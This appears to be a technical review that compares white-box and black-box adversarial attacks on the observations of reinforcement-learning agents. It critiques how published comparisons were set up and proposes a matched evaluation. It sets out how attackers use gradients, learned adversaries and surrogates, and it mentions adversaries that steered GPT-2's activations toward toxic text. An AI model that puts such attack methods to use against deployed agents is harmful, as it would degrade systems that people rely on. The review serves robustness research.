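| Tutankham, A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 134 | 71 |

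With the noise baseline subtracted, SA-RL did at most 9% as much damage as PA-AD on each of the 13 victims, and essentially none on most of them.

Comparing PA-AD with the gradient attacks shows how much of its success comes from planning. The best gradient attack did between 57% and nearly 100% of PA-AD's damage, with a median of 88%. On Seaquest, the DQN agent scored 2,337 under the best gradient attack and 2,304 under PA-AD, a difference that could be due to chance. So when the agent sees images, an attacker gains more from having the victim's gradients than from planning, although planning adds a good deal in Boxing and Alien.

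Larger budgets help SA-RL only a little. In BankHeist, an A2C agent scored 1,228 without an attack. At ε = 3/255, it scored 1,064 under noise, 928 under SA-RL and 284 under PA-AD. Measured from the score under noise, SA-RL's reduction was 17% of PA-AD's.

These results do not rule out that an attacker without the weights could match PA-AD on images. Russo and Proutiere's Pong adversary, like PA-AD, had only a few choices at each step, but those choices came from knowledge of the game rather than the weights.

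### With sensor readings, the advantage mostly disappears

The gap was much smaller on the simulated robots. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO agents at the same budgets Zhang and colleagues used. The PA-AD returns are for the best of 50 adversaries.

| Robot | Inputs | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD | SA-RL's retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 | 84% |
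| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 | 92% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 | 104% |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 | 79% |

PA-AD had its largest advantage on Ant, the robot with the most inputs, as its smaller search would predict.

Sun and colleagues found a wider gap on victims trained with Zhang and colleagues' regularisation. SA-RL did 92% as much damage as PA-AD on Hopper, but only 46% as much on Walker2d, 54% on HalfCheetah and 32% on Ant. The regularised Ant agent scored 2,511 points under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD.

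More recently, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce this advantage in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, where they ran both attacks on 40 victims to test a new defence. They trained each type of adversary with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience. They did about 70 runs with PPO and four with SAC, and kept the strongest adversary from each. The table gives the better of the two algorithms' results for each attack on ordinary victims, averaged over 20 episodes.

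| Victim | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD | SA-RL's retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,917 | −128 | −65 | 101% |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,018 | 871 | 1,460 | 138% |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,895 | 540 | 624 | 103% |
| Ant, PPO | 5,628 | 511 | −404 | 85% |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 | −51 | 1,171 | 112% |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,199 | 2,979 | 3,070 | 171% |
| Walker2d, SAC | 5,866 | 1,911 | 337 | 72% |
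| Ant, SAC | 6,583 | −1,953 | −1,047 | 112% |

SA-RL did more damage to six of these eight victims, though the 171% for Hopper comes from comparing two attacks that barely worked. Across all 40 victims, most of them hardened, SA-RL was stronger against 24 and PA-AD against 16. SA-RL did better against 17 of the 20 HalfCheetah and Hopper victims but only 7 of the 20 Walker2d and Ant victims. Many of the margins are small enough to be due to chance.

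The wider gap on regularised agents also disappeared. SA-RL was ahead on three of the four regularised PPO agents and 12 points behind on the fourth. These agents had memory, which may explain some of the difference from Sun and colleagues' results.

For some victims, the adversary's training algorithm mattered more than access to the weights. The ordinary Hopper PPO agent scored 2,828 under an SA-RL adversary trained with SAC but only 871 under one trained with PPO. On Walker2d the SAC adversary was stronger, and the agent scored 540 against it and 1,961 against the PPO one. An attacker who tries both algorithms without the weights could therefore do more damage than an attacker who has the weights but tries only one algorithm.

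PA-AD may do worse on some of these robots because its director chooses a target action, but the actor's few gradient steps may not find the perturbation that comes closest to causing it. SA-RL outputs the perturbation directly and learns from the result. With only 11 or 17 inputs to perturb, this may be easy enough that PA-AD's smaller search doesn't make up for its actor's errors.

In these tests, Nakanishi and colleagues gave all the learned adversaries, including SA-RL, the victim's state normaliser, which holds the average and spread of each sensor reading. They acknowledged that this resembles white-box access. An attacker who can record the victim's observations could probably estimate these numbers.

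Current work still uses the same robots and budgets. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust training methods, sets ε to 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. But the name PA-AD no longer always refers to the same attack. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an adversary that chooses an action and uses FGSM to make the victim take it, as in the original. In *CIVA* (2026), the baseline called PA-AD is a network that outputs the perturbation directly, without a director or the victim's gradients. This is a form of SA-RL, so its results provide little evidence about how much the weights help an attacker.

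### How much training do the weights save?

In small tasks, the weights can speed up training without changing the final result. In CartPole, which has four inputs, Sun and colleagues found that SA-RL and PA-AD eventually did equal damage, but PA-AD reached that level sooner. This is expected when both attackers can train long enough to reach the fixed minimum.

SA-RL did much worse than PA-AD in MountainCar, even though the task has only two inputs. After the same number of training steps, a DQN victim scored −128 under SA-RL and −199.45 under PA-AD, where −200 is the lowest possible score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the task's sparse rewards, which give SA-RL little to learn from, whereas PA-AD considers only the largest possible shifts in the victim's policy. Russo and Proutiere's black-box adversary did better than SA-RL in MountainCar, though with a different victim and budget,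 so better training might have narrowed SA-RL's gap.

The largest reduction in training steps may come from having fewer failed attempts. In Sun and colleagues' search over 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d, about 20% brought the return below 2,000 for PA-AD, and half of those brought it below 1,000. For SA-RL, only one combination brought it below 2,000. An attacker trying settings in random order would need to train about five PA-AD adversaries on average to get below 2,000, compared with about 110 SA-RL adversaries. At 2 million steps each, that is 10 million steps instead of 220 million.

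The saving in computing time is less certain. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues used graphics cards to train a PA-AD adversary in 1.46 hours and an SA-RL adversary in 1.92 hours. On Ant, the times were 3.76 and 4.88 hours. SA-RL needs a larger network because it has more outputs, but PA-AD has to compute a gradient through the victim at every step.

On ordinary processors, this extra computation can take more time than the smaller network saves. For each combination of robot and defence, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 935 CPU-hours for 1,296 PA-AD adversaries and 275 for 600 SA-RL adversaries, or about 43 CPU-minutes per PA-AD adversary and 28 per SA-RL adversary. Because the paper also searched more than twice as many PA-AD adversaries, its full white-box search took 3.4 times as many CPU-hours as the black-box one.

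Access to the weights therefore more reliably reduces the number of episodes an attacker needs than the amount of computation. This matters most when episodes are hard to collect, such as on a physical robot.

### Planning without practising on the victim

PA-AD still needs live episodes and rewards. The two-stage attack from *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests whether an attacker with the weights has to practise on the victim at all. The attacker trains a reward-minimising agent without involving the victim, then uses PGD to make the victim imitate that agent:

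minimise KL( π(·|ŝ) ‖ π⁻(·|s) ) subject to ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε

where π⁻ is the policy of the reward-minimising agent and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Reinforcement learning still does the planning, but it explores the environment and not the victim's weaknesses.

The two-stage attack was about as strong relative to SA-RL as PA-AD was in Sun and colleagues' tests. SA-RL left returns of −493 on Ant (a retained share of 95% measured against the two-stage attack), 637 on Hopper (83%), 880 on Walker2d (80%) and −658 on HalfCheetah (105%). The two-stage returns come from the median of five reward-minimising agents, not the best run.

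The two-stage attack also works on images. A DQN agent that normally scores 9,402 in Qbert scored 158 under the best gradient attack without planning and 14 under the two-stage attack. In BeamRider, the scores were 134 and 7. The two-stage attack had a smaller advantage on some PPO agents. In Space Invaders, for example, the agent scored 166 under the two-stage attack and 172 under the gradient attack. These scores are averages over only five episodes each, and the Atari tests do not include SA-RL.

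The first stage took 1 million steps per Atari game, compared with 10 to 40 million for training the victims. For the simulated robots, the paper reports only 1,000 steps. That is about one full episode, far too little to learn such a policy, so the figure is probably the number of training updates.

Since the first stage does not involve the victim, an attacker could reuse its result against any agent that performs the same task. But the reward-minimising agent controls its own actions completely, so it may choose a plan that the attacker, who can only influence the victim's actions, cannot carry out. In the delivery-robot example, suppose the budget is large enough to send the robot to the bridge but too small to make it swerve over the edge. The two-stage attack would still choose the bridge, where the robot loses only one point. PA-AD would learn from experience that sending the robot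 back to the depot does more harm.

### Watching the victim's activations

The weights can also help an attacker who never alters an observation. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained opponents to beat a fixed victim in Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of 11. At every step, some of these opponents could see what was happening inside the victim's network. Casper and colleagues did not use gradients. They gave the opponent extra inputs, in four versions:

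| Opponent | What it sees besides the game | Better than the control? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | – |
| Action and value | The victim's action probabilities and value estimate | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Latent | Activations in the last layer before the victim's outputs | Yes (p = 0.00001) |
| Full | All of the above | Yes (p = 0.00002) |

Each type of opponent trained for 50 million steps against 20 victims, which had also trained for 50 million steps. The opponents that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million. They also finished with a better goal difference, which the paper shows only as curves.

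An easier search could explain both the higher final score and the faster learning. The opponent sees the same game as the victim, and the victim's activations and action probabilities are fixed functions of what the victim sees, so with enough training the control could in principle learn to predict them. The victim's value estimate also helps the opponent early in training, because a situation that is good for one side is about equally bad for the other.

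The activations may help mainly because the victim's last layer has already turned the opponents' input, a stack of images of the pitch, into features that matter for playing. If so, activations from a different well-trained player might have helped almost as much. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from knowledge of this particular victim.

Casper and colleagues found a smaller benefit with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. Their adversaries altered the model's internal activations to make it write toxic text, and half of them could also read those activations. The adversaries that could read them did better after 90,000 training steps (p = 0.002), but the two groups were about equal after 150,000. The "black-box" group could still change the activations, so it had more access than black-box attackers elsewhere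 in this literature.

They found no clear benefit from white-box access when they used adversaries to train more robust agents. In HalfCheetah, they trained agents against adversaries that disturbed the agents' actions. Only the white-box adversaries could see the agents' activations and chosen actions. They then tested 25 agents of each kind, with no adversary present, under 64 combinations of friction and body mass. Agents trained against white-box adversaries did better than agents trained without any adversary (p = 0.036), but no better than those trained against black-box adversaries. HalfCheetah's observation is only 17 numbers, so the activations may have added little information. The test also measured how well agents cope with altered physics, not how much damage the adversaries could do.

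Results for training against observation attacks are mixed. Sun and colleagues found that, on all four robots, agents trained against PA-AD had a higher return under their most damaging attack than agents trained against SA-RL had under theirs. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, this was true only for Ant. On Hopper, the lowest return was 1,806 for the agent trained against SA-RL and 1,020 for the one trained against PA-AD.

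## Do published comparisons give both attackers the same conditions?

The difference between white-box and black-box returns measures the benefit of access to the weights only if the two attackers are otherwise alike. Most published attackers also differ in their training data, their number of optimisation steps or their practice against the victim. The table shows how five of the main studies designed their tests.

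| | He and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Inkawhich and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 24 Atari agents, plus robots and football | 5 safe controllers in the main test | 13 Atari agents, 4 ordinary robots | 8 Atari agents hardened against noise | 2 Atari agents, 1 driving agent, 2 robots |
| Scores without an attack | Breakout 356–427, Pong 20–21 | Costs of 0.00–1.14 | Breakout 356, Pong 20–21 | Plotted only | Pong 21 per full game, HalfCheetah 8,257 |
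| Norm and ε | ℓ2, 1.5 (football 2.0) | ℓ∞, 0.003–0.20 in raw sensor units | ℓ∞, 0.0002–0.005 for images, 0.05–0.15 for robots | ℓ∞ and ℓ2, five budgets | ℓ∞, 0.005 and 0.01 (driving 0.05 and 0.10) |
| Frames attacked | All, or only those the method selects | All | All | All, plus a timed attack | All, or all after the first k |
| Optimisation steps per frame | One forward pass for AAT, unclear for the rest | 25 for the black-box attack, 60 or 100 for the white-box ones | On Atari, 1 for FGSM and PA-AD, 10 for the rest | 1, or several for the iterative attack | 1 for FGSM |
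| Attacker's preparation or queries | AAT: 40,000 episodes, with the victim or with surrogates | 20 recordings and 12,000 steps in a matching environment | 2–10 million live steps per learned adversary | About 5.3 million recorded steps | Up to 14,112 queries per image |
| Evaluation episodes | 10 | 50 | 1,000 (Atari), 50 (robots) | 10 | Not stated |
| Noise baseline | None | Yes | Yes | In a separate test | Only for reused perturbations |
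| White-box attack | Yes, the same nine methods | Yes, mostly other methods | Yes, other methods | None | Yes, FGSM |

Inkawhich and colleagues' attacker and Fan and colleagues' attacker both learn about the victim only from recordings. Fan and colleagues' attacker has 6,000 recorded steps for each car or drone task. If each training iteration is one batch of 64 examples, Inkawhich and colleagues' attacker goes through about 53 sets of 100,000 steps, almost 900 times as many.

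### What "black-box" permits

All five studies use the term "black-box" for attackers without the weights, but they differ in what else the attacker may have. In the study by He and colleagues, the attacker may train surrogates in the unattacked environment, with rewards. Inkawhich and colleagues forbid this, which rules out the standard transfer attack. Their attacker eavesdrops instead, and may record the victim's actions, which a transfer attacker never sees.

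SA-RL needs no surrogate or prior recordings, but it runs the victim for millions of steps under perturbations the attacker chooses. Sun and colleagues call it a black-box attack, and it has no limit on the number of live episodes. Fan and colleagues count any evaluation of the victim beyond its normal operation as a query, including those made during the attacker's training. By that standard, training one SA-RL adversary for 2 million steps takes 2 million queries, while Fan and colleagues' own attack takes none.

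Xiao and colleagues use the loosest definition of a black-box attacker, who lacks the victim's weights but may know its architecture and may be able to query it. They state in their summary of attacks that the transfer attack does not need the architecture, but one of the two versions they tested uses a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim.

These differences affect which baselines a study includes. In their summary of earlier work, Fan and colleagues state that attacks using substitute models need victim queries and no interaction with the environment. That is true when the attacker trains a copy on the victim's outputs, but He and colleagues' transfer attack needs the environment and no queries. A surrogate trained only on the task's rewards would therefore have met Fan and colleagues' access rules, but random noise is the only baseline with the same access in their main simulated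 comparison. They tested MAD on a surrogate only with the physical robot. The simulated results show that their attack usually beats noise, but not how it compares with an ordinary transfer attack.

A broad definition of "black-box" makes the gap look smaller. SA-RL trains its attack against the victim, which many attackers without the weights cannot do, so including it in an average over "black-box attacks" overstates the damage those attackers could cause.

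### Is Robust Sarsa a black-box attack?

The 2024 survey by Schott and colleagues lists Robust Sarsa as a black-box extension, but the attack's formula suggests otherwise. Like other critic attacks, it changes the observation u in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(u)). By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇ᵤ Q(s, π(u)) = ( ∂π/∂u )ᵀ · ∇ₐ Q(s, a), with a = π(u)

Robust Sarsa learns Q from the victim's episodes, so the attacker gets the right-hand factor without the victim's own critic. The left-hand factor is how fast the victim's action changes with each input number, and calculating it exactly requires the actor's weights. Sun and colleagues likewise describe Robust Sarsa as an existing critic attack with a newly learned Q network, and they treat the paper that introduced it as assuming a known victim policy.

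The survey may only mean that the attacker doesn't need the critic from training. An attacker could also replace the left-hand factor with a copy's gradient or a finite-difference estimate, which would make the whole attack black-box. But the published returns come from attacks that used the actor's weights.

Whether Robust Sarsa is labeled white-box or black-box makes a large difference to the comparison. On the four ordinary robots that both Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues attacked, it did between 126% and 196% as much damage as MAD. A reader who classified Robust Sarsa as black-box would therefore conclude that attackers do better without the weights.

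### Losing the victim along with the weights

He and colleagues run every attack in both settings, which is the fairest design in the table, but some of their attackers lose access to more than the victim's weights in the black-box setting. White-box AAT learns from episodes of the victim under attack, while black-box AAT learns only from episodes of surrogates. The difference between the two returns therefore overstates the benefit of access to the weights, because it also includes the benefit of learning from the victim's episodes.

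This problem is probably worse for AdvRL-GAN, which was proposed as a black-box attack. It uses reinforcement learning to learn to generate perturbations, so moving it to the white-box setting may change only which agent it trains on. If so, the gap between its white-box and black-box results is weak evidence of how much gradients help an attacker.

Three of the nine methods also choose which frames to attack: Kos and Song's timed attack, the similar one by Lin and colleagues, and EDGE. In the black-box setting, the surrogate presumably both chooses the frames and supplies the gradients. If so, bad frame choices and bad gradients can both weaken the attack, and readers can't tell from a single return how much each contributed.

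In another test, He and colleagues tried to equalise the amount of interaction. They assumed each user could run the victim for at most 1,000 episodes per day, and gave AdvRL-GAN and AAT 10,000 episodes each. AdvRL-GAN had to collect its own episodes, while AAT received a random selection from a set in which an attack, apparently FGSM, had already cut the victim's return by 50–80%. If FGSM used the victim's own gradients, AAT gained white-box knowledge through its training data. AAT's episodes were more useful, so the test favours AAT despite the equal number of episodes.

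### Unequal effort

Fan and colleagues gave their own black-box attack 25 optimisation steps per frame, their version of MAD 100, and the attacks they took from Liu and colleagues 60. Their attack and MAD both use steps of 0.05ε, so moving an input number from one edge of the allowed range to the other takes 40 steps. With 25 steps, an attack can reach the edge but has few steps left to correct a number it moved the wrong way, while 100 steps are enough to cross the whole range twice. This mismatch favours the white-box attackers, so it can't explain why the black-box attack beat the critic attacks in 7 of 15 tests.

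The attacks also have different goals, and extra steps may not help an attack that optimizes for the wrong one. Fan and colleagues also test a single objective with the surrogate's gradients and with the victim's. This test is much more useful for measuring how much access to the victim's weights adds than their comparison with other attacks.

The comparison also puts white-box attackers at a disadvantage in MetaDrive, the driving simulator. The deployed controller there includes a speed filter that can change the actor's output before the car carries it out, but the white-box attacks that use the actor's gradients ignore this filter. The filter can therefore undo the change a perturbation makes to the actor's output. The black-box attack beat both critic attacks at all three MetaDrive budgets, which make up three of its seven wins. A white-box attacker who took the filter into account might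 have done better.

The critic attack on the physical robot was also at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues' attacks need a critic that rates actions, but this victim's cost critic rates only situations. Fan and colleagues had to use that critic instead, and found that its ratings barely changed within the budget. The attack's poor result is therefore weak evidence about how much a good critic would help.

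Sun and colleagues may have given SA-RL, the black-box attacker, more attempts than PA-AD. Their SA-RL returns on the four ordinary robots match those of Zhang and colleagues to the digit, so they probably reused those results. This is reasonable because the victims and budgets are the same. But Zhang and colleagues picked the best of 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries, whereas the PA-AD returns come from the best of 50. The extra attempts favour SA-RL, so they probably don't explain PA-AD's lead on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d.

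Inkawhich and colleagues' comparison was uneven because the surrogate shared the victim's architecture and the imitator did not. The imitator still did about as well, so it might have done better than the surrogate in a fairer test.

When Xiao and colleagues test attacks that reuse a perturbation, they leave the first k frames unperturbed. With k = 60 in a 500-frame drive, the victim drives undisturbed for 12% of the test. On Enduro, k = 160 worked better than 10 or 60, and it would leave 32% of a test of that length undisturbed. Comparing this attack with ordinary FGSM, which starts at the first frame, overstates the gap.

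They also ran a fairer comparison, in which the white-box and black-box attackers average their gradients over the same opening frames and start at the same time. Random noise starts after the same frame too, so only the source of the perturbation differs. They did not run a matching white-box attack for the version that uses only the 20% of frames with the most varied Q values.

### A baseline that is weaker than its designers found

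In He and colleagues' white-box tests on Breakout, PA-AD did less damage than FGSM to all four victims. The A3C agent, for example, scored 53.87 under PA-AD and 35.45 under FGSM. Across all six Atari games, PA-AD was weaker than FGSM on 14 of 24 victims. In Sun and colleagues' tests, PA-AD did more damage than FGSM to all 13 Atari victims.

He et al. suggest that PA-AD is weak because it uses only the current state and doesn't account for earlier perturbations. But FGSM doesn't account for them either, so this can't explain why PA-AD did worse than FGSM.

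There are several innocent explanations. Sun and colleagues designed and tuned PA-AD for very small perturbation budgets under the ℓ∞ norm, while He and colleagues used much larger budgets under the ℓ2 norm. PA-AD's performance also depends on its training settings, and He and colleagues do not say how many settings they tried.

The two attacks may also have taken different numbers of gradient steps. In their comparison of running times, He and colleagues describe FGSM as computing gradients over multiple steps. Their FGSM took 5.3 milliseconds per Pong frame, more than three times as long as a pass through AAT's six-layer transformer. One gradient through the victim's small network should be quick, so their FGSM may be an iterative attack. If PA-AD kept its usual single step, it was at a disadvantage.

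Whatever the cause, a weak white-box run makes the black-box version of the same attack look too strong by comparison. On Pong, transferred PA-AD keeps more than 100% of white-box PA-AD's effect against both the TRPO and PPO agents, but 84% of white-box FGSM's effect against the TRPO agent and 90% against the PPO agent.

Some of the inconsistencies are probably typing errors. For example, the Breakout table gives the TRPO agent's unattacked score as 415.64 in the white-box half and 412.64 in the black-box half, with the same standard deviation. Using one score instead of the other changes FGSM's retained share by less than one percentage point.

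An error in the Qbert scores matters much more. The table lists the PPO agent's unattacked score as 2,458.68, but the text lists it as 24,583.68. The other three agents score between 17,891 and 22,841, so the table is probably missing a digit. When calculated from the black-box AAT returns in a separate table, the retained share is 79% with the lower score and 98% with the higher one.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be subtracted

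Filling the table's missing entries by combining a white-box score from one study with a black-box score from another can mislead. On Breakout, Sun and colleagues' A2C agent scores 356 without an attack and 44 under white-box PA-AD. He and colleagues' A3C agent, trained with nearly the same algorithm, scores 385 without an attack and 20 under black-box AAT. Subtracting the white-box score from the black-box score gives an absolute gap of −24 points, which would suggest that the attacker does better without the weights.

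The budgets rule out this comparison. Sun and colleagues let each of the 28,224 input numbers change by 0.0005, so the ℓ2 length of a perturbation is at most

0.0005 × √28,224 = 0.084

He and colleagues allowed a length of 1.5, about 18 times as much as Sun and colleagues. Both studies ran FGSM with the weights, and its results show how much such differences can matter. FGSM left Sun and colleagues' agent with 86 points and He and colleagues' agent with 35. This 51-point difference between two white-box attacks of the same name is twice the supposed gap between white-box and black-box attacks.

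Converting the scores to percentages would not make them comparable, because the share of its score that an agent keeps also depends on the budget. Rescaling ε would not be enough either, because the two agents differ in their training and network architecture, and Sun and colleagues' agent samples its actions from its policy. The two FGSM attacks may also have used different numbers of steps.

### A matched comparison

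A fair test would give every attacker the same objective and change one part of their access at a time. Critic attacks suit this well because their gradient has two factors, one from the Q function and one, ∂π/∂u, from the actor. Researchers would give every attacker the same Q function and change only the source of ∂π/∂u. All attackers could use the clean environment and its rewards, and they would get ∂π/∂u from the following sources.

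| Source of ∂π/∂u | What the attacker has lost since the row above |
|---|---|
| The victim's actor | – |
| Finite differences on the victim, with a limit on queries | The weights |
| A copy trained on recordings, with the victim's architecture and algorithm | The queries |
| A surrogate with the victim's architecture and algorithm | The recordings |
| A surrogate with a different architecture | The architecture |
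| A surrogate that also uses a different algorithm | The algorithm |
| Random signs | Any model of the policy |

Every attack would perturb the same frames and use the same starting point, step size and number of steps, except the one in the last row, which needs no optimisation. A second round would keep the victim's actor but vary the Q function, using first the victim's own critic, then one learned from the victim's episodes, then a surrogate's. A third round would remove the environment to find out how much the surrogates depend on it. Fan and colleagues already compare two levels of access in this way, by running tests with the surrogate's gradients and with the victim's.

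Learned adversaries need a separate test because they plan over whole episodes. Attackers with and without the victim's weights should get the same number of live steps and training runs. Plotting the victim's return against the number of live steps would show whether access to the weights makes the final attack stronger or only reduces the live steps needed to train it.

The researchers would repeat each test over a range of budgets ε, from one where the white-box attack barely works to one where it drives the return to its minimum. Doubling ε each time would cover this range with few tests. They should also report the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations, because two attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit may change the observation by different amounts overall.

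Each result should come with four separate counts: steps in the clean environment, recorded steps of the victim, live steps under attack, and extra queries. A single total would be misleading because a real attacker may be able to run a million simulated steps but not a hundred live ones. The live steps should include those used on failed adversaries.

Fifty episodes per attack are often too few. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, returns under noise and under MAD had a standard deviation of about 1,200 points. With 50 episodes of each attack, the standard error of the difference is about 250 points, and reducing it to about 60 would take 800 episodes of each. Starting every attack from the same set of initial situations, as Fan and colleagues do in their car and drone tasks, may reduce the error further without more episodes.

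Picking the best of many adversaries adds another error. If 200 equally strong adversaries each ran for 50 episodes with that standard deviation, the luckiest would appear about 470 points more damaging than it is. Rerunning the chosen adversary on fresh episodes removes this error. But more episodes cannot make up for having only one victim, because an agent trained from a different seed may respond differently. The researchers should therefore train several victims per task and report the gap for each.
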